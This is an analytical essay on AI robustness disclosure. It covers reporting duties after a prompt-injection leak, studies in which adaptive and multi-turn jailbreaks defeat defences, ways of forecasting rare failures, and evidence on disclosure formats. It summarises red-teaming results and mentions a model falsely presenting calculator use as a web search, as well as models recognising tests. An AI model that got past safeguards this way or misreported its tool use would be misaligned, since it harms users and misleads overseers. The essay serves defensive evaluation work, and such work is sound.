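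The GDPR applies most clearly. The company decides how and why to use its customers' data, so it must inform the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, which gives it until 15:00 on Thursday. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this limit to 96 hours. Because criminals can use bank details for fraud, the company will probably have to warn the 2,000 customers too. The GDPR requires the supplier to tell the company without undue delay, which it has done.

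The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the supplier if the assistant is a product that customers install, such as an add-in for a mail program. In that case, because attackers have used the weakness, the supplier must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. It must also inform affected users, including other customers where appropriate. If the assistant is purely an online service, the Act may not apply.

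The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not apply, because a customer-service assistant isn't high-risk. It could apply if a recruitment assistant leaked applicants' data in 2028, after the postponed rules had begun. The leak could count as a serious incident if it breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The supplier would then have at most 15 days to report it. The supplier would also need to preserve the vulnerable version, because until it informs the authorities, Article 73 bars its investigation from altering the system in ways that could obscure the causes.

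It is less clear whether the company that developed the underlying model must report. If the model has systemic risk and the developer signed the Code, the developer must consider whether the model indirectly led to a breach of fundamental rights, which it would have to report within 15 days. The developer could argue that the supplier's missing safeguards caused the leak, and the supplier could reply that the model followed the instruction. Neither the Act nor the Code clearly settles how much the model must contribute to a breach before the developer has to report it.

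Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would require a report of the leak. The supplier isn't a frontier developer, New York's law isn't yet in force, and the leak caused no death, injury or catastrophe. If some of the customers lived in the United States, state data breach laws might still require the company to notify them. The FDA's rules don't apply because the assistant isn't a medical device.

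Suppose instead that a friendly researcher had found the same weakness before anyone exploited it. The GDPR would not require notification, because there was no breach, and the Cyber Resilience Act would not require a report, because no attacker was exploiting the weakness. The supplier could fix the problem quietly and leave its published figure of 6 failures in 600 unchanged, even though it now knew of an attack that those tests had missed. Whether existing customers heard about it would depend on their contracts and the supplier's disclosure policy.

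## What risk remains after mitigation, and whether testing predicts it

The supplier in the last example had tested its assistant, added a mail filter and published an honest figure, but attackers still got in through calendar invitations, which its tests had not covered. Risk can also remain for other reasons. Attackers may keep trying until something works. Customers may use settings that nobody tested. Two safeguards may interfere with each other, and the model or its data may change after the test. The developer may also knowingly leave a risk in place because removing it would make the product less useful.

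Most of these are also reasons to doubt that figures measured before release predict what happens after it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how accurate such predictions are.

### Attacks unlike those in the test

People who design defences often test them against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences against attackers who adapt. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with the method they expected to work best. The options were three kinds of automated attack, which revise each attempt based on earlier results, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

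Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences try to make the user's request stand out from text that the model should only read. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four other defences are detectors that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth.

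These percentages don't measure the chance that the next malicious email will work. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the results can't rank the 12. But a near-zero success rate for known attacks was clearly almost useless for predicting how a defence would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

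Automated adaptive tests can also miss attacks. On a selection of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all. A supplier that has tested only with software should expect people to find more attacks.

### Attackers who keep trying

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that in Gray Swan's public prompt injection competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended. About 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, produced about 60 successes across 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, succeeded in all 37.

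Working attacks also carry over from one model to another. The organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the competition. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who spends weeks on the strongest product may therefore be able to attack its competitors with little extra work. A supplier that tests only its own product, on a fixed budget, will miss this risk.

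### Settings that differ from the tested ones

One setting can greatly change a model's robustness. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 proprietary models for the technology company Cisco. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker revises the request over the course of a conversation. These attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43.47% of the time with it on. A customer who turned reasoning off to save time or money would have had about twice the attack success rate.

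The type of attack mattered just as much. The table shows seven of the 15 configurations. The single-prompt rates for the two Amazon Nova models are calculated from the differences Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
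| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Nova 2 Lite was the fourth worst of the 15 models on single prompts and the best on multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro looked much safer than either Nova model on single prompts but far more dangerous on multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 were almost level on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

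Conley and Chang attribute the reversals to the difference between one turn and several, but that can't fully explain them. An attacker with several turns can stop after the first, so extra turns can't make the same attack less successful. The Nova models must have done better partly because the two tests used different requests and methods. Whatever the cause, buyers have reason for caution, because the rate from one set of attacks failed to predict the rate on another, or even how the models ranked.

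Cisco sells security products for AI, so it benefits if buyers distrust developers' own figures. Its researchers tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, and they deliberately included difficult prompts. The multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, so many were probably not independent, and the published margins of error are likely too narrow. Developers have since replaced the tested models with newer ones, so the ranking is useless to buyers today.

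Conley and Chang propose that developers publish multi-turn success rates for each of five attack strategies. Under their proposals, developers could also hold back a release if results worsened by more than 3 percentage points for any of the three most effective single-prompt techniques or the three worst kinds of content. Developers would also review by hand any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points, a gap found in eight of the 15 models.

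The first proposal would fit easily into a robustness profile, because models differed by about 80 to 90 points within each strategy. The 15-point rule is cruder, because it would exclude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only 9 points. A rule based on the ratio would include it. Conley and Chang also want developers to disclose how settings such as reasoning affect safety, which is probably their most useful suggestion for a customer.

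Testing whole products would narrow the gap between test conditions and actual use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for prompt injections against agent software that companies use in production.

### Safeguards that interfere and models that change

Safeguards can interfere with each other, as they did in Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1. A classifier meant to prevent misuse in cybersecurity passed requests to an older model, and every successful attack in the coding tests was against that older model. Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several detectors combined, although the researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

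A new version of a model can be less robust than the old one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) first compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. Another AI model tried to get each of them to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

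The attacking model tried two kinds of attack on all three target models. In the first, it used the target's answers to guide its search for a prompt that worked. In the second, it reworded each request once to make it persuasive, without feedback.

| Model | Search with feedback | One persuasive rewording | Both together | Attempts that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% | 91.0% |
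| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% | 56.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall, but Franco tested it with a newer attacking model, which may account for part of the difference. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both rates about equally, whereas the persuasion rate rose far more. This argument is not very convincing, because a single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can use feedback to make up for poor wording. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so.

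The result for child safety is firmer, because a stronger attacker can't explain a fall in the success rate. In the search attack, the rate on those requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's figure was therefore a poor predictor of its successor's, even where the successor had improved. Similarly, the attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, although this comparison favours the newer model because some of the attacks were chosen for having beaten the older one.

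The rate of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that, for many kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next model. Possible causes include changes in what users asked and OpenAI's updates to the model's standing instructions.

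### Risk accepted in exchange for usefulness

Any useful product carries some risk that its developer could have removed by making the model refuse more. For example, Anthropic loosens its safeguards for the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.1, and accepts that a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account at one of them would face weaker safeguards than a member of the public does.

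Franco's figures show how much refusals can affect a success rate. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, and an empty answer can't be harmful. Among the attempts each model answered, the search attack succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so nearly all of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from answering less often. But under the persuasion attack, Fable 5 remained much more robust even among the requests it answered.

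All of these requests were harmful, so the study can't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would have refused. It also can't show whether Anthropic deliberately accepted more risk when Fable 5.1 began to answer more often. A developer that makes such a choice should publish both the attack success rate and the share of harmless requests the model blocks. Otherwise a customer may mistake a less cautious product for a badly defended one, or the reverse.

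### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A model may answer millions of requests after passing a test of only a few thousand. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many failures to expect by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold on this measure. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts but would happen about 100 times in 10 million uses.

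Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before any had occurred. A prompt that fails every time in a short test may still work once in 10,000 tries. Instead of recording only success or failure, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, they found that approximately

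ln(−ln p) = c − k ln n

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous prompts in the small test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast is about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

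Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but if the forecast is 1%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. In their tests of the worst prompt, about a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

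A second method forecasts what an attacker will achieve by repeating an attack. Successes tend to cluster, as they did in Anthropic's tests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. If A(n) is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once within n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

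A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the small test and is lower when more of the requests almost never succeed. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80% when α is 0.4, but only 60% when α is 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which of two attacks is more dangerous can depend on how many times the attacker tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

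Both forecasting methods assume that the attacker keeps using the same kinds of prompt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt and that users may put a model to new uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that forecasts tend to be too low when a released system receives a rare kind of input that was missing from the test. If the model's results on common inputs are a poor guide to its results on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common ones can succeed. The supplier, for example, could not have calculated the risk from calendar invitations from 600 ordinary emails. The paper proposes training models so that their failures become easier to forecast.

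### Forecasting misbehaviour in ordinary use

OpenAI has run the most direct check of whether forecasts made before release come true. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They graded these replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. After release, they graded the new model's real answers in the same way. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

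When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For forbidden content, OpenAI's system cards also report a test that reuses prompts that caused trouble in the past. The forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time for this content, while the system-card test did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Readers of those cards therefore had little reason to think a better score meant the new model would produce forbidden content less often in use.

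The new method also predicted the rates themselves fairly accurately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Some forecast errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than the assumption for 8.

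Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation imitated the model's tools badly, and OpenAI can probably improve that imitation. Replaying real conversations also avoids the common problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

Outside evaluators can't usually see private conversations, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public ones. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough for an independent evaluator to notice a large problem.

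This evidence doesn't show that a developer can forecast attacks. OpenAI says that its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages and that developers still need adversarial tests for rare failures. The same AI graders scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour they failed to detect is missing from both. The main study also excluded business accounts, file attachments and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. An email assistant would probably fall into at least one of those groups.

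### What test attackers have that real ones lack

Developers can reasonably reply to alarming test results that test attackers often have advantages real ones lack. In Gray Swan's competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both. The organisers therefore describe the success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

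Nasr and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. One of the 12 defences relies partly on keeping this secret. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy helped but fell far short of making the defence safe.

Anthropic points out that real attackers also risk detection each time they retry, but the risk of detection offers less protection when attacks work quickly. In Franco's search attack on Fable 5, 247 of 477 apparent successes came at the first step.

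The competition's rates aren't an upper limit either, because they usually leave out harmful actions that the agent didn't conceal. An agent that deletes a customer's files harms the customer even if it admits doing so. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published attack success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the harmful actions also met the concealment criterion, so they occurred at about four times its attack success rate of 0.5%. The rates also average over participants of very different skill, while a company has to worry about the most skilled attackers.

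Developers are right that a test result shouldn't be read as the share of real attacks that will succeed. But the real share could also be higher than the test result, so a buyer can't assume it will be lower.

### Which forecasts a pre-release figure can support

A high attack success rate is more trustworthy than a low one. If testers broke a system in half the scenarios, it has a serious weakness that a capable attacker with the same access can probably exploit until the developer changes the system. If they broke it in none, the test shows only that those testers failed with those methods. A high rate therefore supports restricting the system, but a low rate doesn't by itself justify giving it access to a payment system.

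The supplier of the email assistant can use its 6 failures in 600 to predict roughly how often similar attacks would succeed against the same version with the same settings. It could extend that forecast to more attempts if it also recorded how success varied between scenarios. It could forecast ordinary mistakes by replaying recent mail with customers' consent, but should expect an occasional error as large as OpenAI's. It can't forecast how many customers will lose data next year, because that depends on how many criminals attack, what new attacks they invent and what the assistant can access by then.

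A buyer can rely more on a large gap between two products tested against the same attacks, but Cisco's results showed that a different kind of attack may reverse the ranking.

Suppliers could make their forecasts more credible by publishing them before release and reporting the errors afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers do this in their system cards. A buyer could then check how accurate a supplier's earlier forecasts were before relying on the next one.

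## Whether readers use a structured form better than prose

A supplier's record of past forecasts helps only a buyer who reads it, understands it and acts on it. Supporters of robustness profiles think a fixed form makes buyers more likely to do so and shows what the supplier left out. Critics reply that people ignore labels or misread them, and that companies fill them in badly.

A structured form can affect a document's completeness, readers' comprehension and readers' decisions, and people often cite evidence about one of these effects as if it settled another. A document is complete if it contains the facts a reader needs. Readers comprehend it if they can answer questions about those facts, and their decisions improve if they more often choose the option that suits them. A complete document can be unreadable, and a buyer may fully understand that an assistant leaks mail in 1% of tests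 but still buy the wrong one. A survey in which practitioners approve of a form's fields measures none of these effects.

### The drug facts box

The best-known experiments come from medicine. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe a one-page table that shows how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without a drug. In their earlier randomized trial of 231 American adults, 68% of those who saw advertisements containing the box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements.

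A companion trial covered heart drugs. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, it had 219 participants, and both trials compared the box with the "brief summary" that drug advertisements usually carry. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of the people who saw the box correctly judged how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

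These effects are very large, but they can't be attributed to the layout alone, because ordinary drug advertisements seldom give the numbers. In an earlier analysis of magazine advertisements, Schwartz and Woloshin found that only 13% contained any data on benefit. The control group therefore often lacked the facts as well as the table. The trials are strong evidence for publishing failure rates, but much weaker evidence that a table is better than a paragraph with the same rates. Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box and declared that they were shareholders in a company they had co-founded.

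Their later work suggests that a table needs some prose. In a national trial with 2,944 participants, some people also received a short explanation of why a drug that improves a test result may not improve health. Of those people, 71% chose a cholesterol drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who received no explanation. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%. A robustness profile could put a sentence beside a 0% attack success rate to explain that the attacks came from a fixed list.

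### The same facts in a table and in text

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) randomly assigned 2,305 UK adults to read about flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections, either in a table or in text with identical content. Participants could see the information while they answered 12 questions. Those with the table got 79.6% right and those with the text 69.7%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The table appeared to help people at every level of education. After about six weeks, without the information in front of them, the table group remembered 29.8% and the text group 27.7%.

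The table made almost no difference to what people decided. About 63% of its readers would recommend the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% of those who read the text. Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clearly best option, so nobody could mark a decision as right or wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that better comprehension is useless. The trial is good evidence about comprehension but provides almost none about the quality of decisions.

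Some participants also thought "out of 100 people" in the table meant that researchers had studied only 100 people, when it expressed a rate. In a robustness profile, the 600 in "6 of 600" is the actual size of the test, so the form should say "600 scenarios tested".

Other trials have found smaller benefits or none. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, includes three comparisons of tables with text. Two found no significant difference. Among men reading about prostate cancer, 61% of those given a table answered the questions correctly, against 64% of those given text. Among women reading about breast cancer, the shares were 60% and 61%. In the third comparison, on ear infections, readers of the table did better, by 85% to 72%. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports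 that just two small trials of fact boxes were found for a German guideline on health information, which made no clear recommendation.

Mühlbauer, Prinz and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, compared a facts box with prose containing the same numbers. They gave each of 397 German laypeople one of four leaflets about an invented drug and asked how many cases of each side effect the drug caused. The table shows the share who answered correctly for two of the side effects.

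| Leaflet | High blood sugar (3 extra cases per 100 people) | Anaemia (no extra cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts box | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Facts box with reading instructions | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Prose with numbers | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| Standard leaflet | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The standard leaflet failed because it omitted how often people have these problems without the drug, so readers could only guess. Adding that rate mattered far more than the choice between a table and prose. Readers did better with prose than with the plain box on one question and much worse on the other. Mühlbauer and colleagues did not design the study to compare the new leaflets with each other, and they warn that chance may explain the differences, although both gaps exceed the margins of error.

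The reading instructions helped people find the number of cases the drug caused, but fewer people could then say how many cases occurred in total (53% for high blood sugar, down from 68%). Many answered both questions with the number of cases the drug caused. Similarly, a profile that emphasises how much a mail filter reduces attacks could distract buyers from the attacks that still succeed.

Laypeople may read differently from a company's security team. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* reviews five randomized trials of summaries for people who write clinical guidelines. Three found that a new format improved understanding, and two found no significant difference. One small trial compared a long research review alone with the same review plus a summary table. Adding the table raised the share of correct answers about one group's risk from 44% to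 93%, and about another's from 11% to 87%. A developer that already publishes a long system card faces a similar choice, and this result favours putting a profile at the front.

### Privacy policies in a standard format

Privacy policies resemble AI documentation more closely than drug leaflets do, because companies write them about their own conduct, often at great length. Kelley and colleagues designed a privacy label modelled on nutrition labels. In a laboratory study, 24 participants found information faster and more accurately with the label than in ordinary policies.

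A larger study was less encouraging. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2008) tested 749 internet users on the policies of six companies. Each person saw one policy as ordinary prose, a standardized bulleted report, or a "layered" notice (a one-page summary linked to the full text). People did not reliably understand the companies' practices in any format. Across all formats, 91% knew whether the site used cookies, but only 46% correctly answered a question about telemarketing, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

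The benefit of the standard report depended on how good the prose was. Only 33% of people who read Disney's 13-page policy learned that they could unsubscribe from marketing email through a link, compared with 85% of those who read the standard report. O'Reilly's policy was 928 words long, and 93% of its readers found the link, compared with 79% of those who read the standard report, which was about twice as long. Each version had only about 50 readers, so the O'Reilly gap is uncertain, but the Disney gap is too large to dismiss. A profile will probably help most where a developer has scattered its results over many pages, as Anthropic did with its injection tests.

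Layered notices saved people time but made them less accurate on topics the summary left out, apparently because few opened the full policy. Only 18% found the unsubscribe link in Microsoft's layered notice. If a robustness disclosure puts a success rate on its first page and the fact that nobody tested attachments on a later one, many buyers will see only the rate.

### The case against mandated disclosure

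All these experiments gave people a document and asked them to use it, but outside the laboratory most people don't look at one. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *the nutrition label approach to privacy policies* (2016) describes repeated studies in which consumers ignored privacy policies, and suggests that some people have resigned themselves to losing their data or don't care. McDonald and colleagues cite a study in which 26% of people read privacy policies, and believe the share is far lower in ordinary life.

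Critics of mandated disclosure cite such findings. They argue that requiring a company to publish a risk helps only if people read the warning, understand it and change what they do. Even when they don't, the company still pays to write the document, and may use it to argue that customers accepted the risk. Lawmakers may also choose disclosure because it is easier than banning a dangerous product or setting a minimum standard.

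An advisory committee and Congress asked the US Food and Drug Administration to consider the facts box for drug information. According to Mühlbauer and colleagues, the agency declined to require a single standardized format with numbers because this "would not broadly improve health care decision making". The heartburn trial is evidence against that view, though it tested a choice on paper between two drugs, not what patients take.

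Companies can also fill in a form with meaningless content if they have to submit it but nobody checks it. Slides from the University of Chicago describe P3P, a standard for stating a website's privacy practices in short codes that a browser could read. Internet Explorer rejected certain cookies from sites that supplied no codes, but it didn't check whether the codes made sense. It accepted one statement that contained the letters "AMZN" and another in which Facebook wrote that it had no P3P policy. A buyer who requires a robustness profile from every supplier but never reads the profiles gives suppliers the same incentive to submit meaningless ones.

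These objections are weaker for companies than for consumers. A company about to connect an assistant to its payment system has more reason to read a disclosure than someone visiting a website, and in a company of 300 employees, one competent reader can protect them all. Researchers, insurers and journalists can also read disclosures on behalf of people who don't. But procurement staff are busy too, and a security team that receives forty disclosures a year may check only that each one exists.

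### What AI documents contain

Research on AI documentation mostly measures completeness. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early audit, examined every model card on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and these models accounted for about 90% of downloads. An automated search for standard sections found one on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in only 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time.

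A template alone evidently won't make people fill it in. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked 378 cards by hand. On average, 17.4% of the expected sections had suitable content, 8.8% had a heading with nothing under it, and 2.3% had text that didn't match the heading. Card writers had therefore left nearly a third of the sections they included blank, though readers can at least see those blanks.

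More recent cards cover safety more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found safety evaluations in about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards, though many were superficial. Its sample differs too much from the 2022 one to show how much practice has improved.

The largest developers have recently become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because of new questions and the addition of four companies that scored poorly. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Most companies published risk evaluations but gave outsiders too little detail to repeat them. Stanford University (2025) adds that Meta published no technical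 report for Llama 4 and that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

Developers of AI agents disclose even less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety fields. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just of the model inside it.

The transparency index also provides the best evidence that fixed questions get companies to disclose facts they had left out. The 2023 index scored companies on 100 indicators using only what they had already published, and the average score was 37. The 2024 index kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports that addressed them. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose to 58. There was no control group, and public attention may have helped, but companies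 had evidently been able to answer many questions that their own documents didn't cover. The later decline suggests that companies don't keep answering when the form is voluntary.

None of these audits tested whether anyone understood the documents. Reuel and colleagues came a little closer by interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about their evaluation cards. Readers said which fields they considered essential, which helps with design, but the interviews didn't measure comprehension.

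Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards change behaviour by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then comparing their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch. Even a clear rise would not show that people had chosen better, because a good robustness disclosure should sometimes persuade a buyer not to use the product.

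### An experiment with buyers

Medical research provides evidence on comprehension and some on decisions, while the AI audits mainly concern completeness. An experiment on robustness disclosure would have to measure decisions directly. Researchers could recruit people who choose software for companies and randomly give each of them a profile, a prose report, or both. All three versions would contain the same facts, and a skilled writer would prepare the prose so that bad writing wouldn't explain any advantage of the profile.

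Each participant would read a description of a company and choose one of two email assistants for it. Suppose the first leaks data in 6 of 600 test scenarios with its mail filter on and in 96 of 600 with it off. The second has no filter and leaks data in 18 of 600. If the company's mail system can't run the filter, the second assistant is safer, at 3% against 16%, but a buyer who compares only each assistant's best figure will choose the first. Other cases could depend on how many attempts the attacker had or on an untested condition. Participants should also set the assistant's permissions, because requiring approval for outgoing mail may protect the company more than switching suppliers.

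The researchers would fix the right answers in advance and ask comprehension questions only after the choice, so that participants don't learn from the questions what to look for. They should also give participants a financial stake in their choice. The University of Chicago slides describe a shopping study in which people bought goods with their own credit cards and kept whatever they didn't spend from a fixed payment. In the proposed study, the safer assistant could cost more, and participants' pay could depend on both the price and the simulated losses from attacks.

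If 60% of buyers chose correctly with prose, the researchers would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70%. They would need only about 80 per group to detect an increase to 80%. Professional buyers are hard to recruit, so the smaller study is more realistic, but it could easily miss an improvement as large as the one Brick and colleagues found in comprehension.

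Giving everyone the same facts would not test one of the main arguments for a profile, that it makes omissions visible. A second stage could test this by giving real suppliers identical test records that include one embarrassing result and one condition nobody tested. Half the suppliers would fill in a form, half would write prose, and new buyers would choose based on what they wrote. The researchers could also add a danger that fits none of the form's fields, to see whether a completed form makes buyers less alert to it. They could also place the disclosure behind a link among price lists and contracts for some participants, and count how many open it.

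The results could point to different policies. If buyers did best with both documents, developers should put a profile at the front of the report they already write. If suppliers hid the embarrassing result in either format, outside checks would matter more than the template. If buyers understood the profile better but still chose the riskier assistant, a safe default, such as requiring approval for every outgoing message, would probably protect them more than any improvement to the document.
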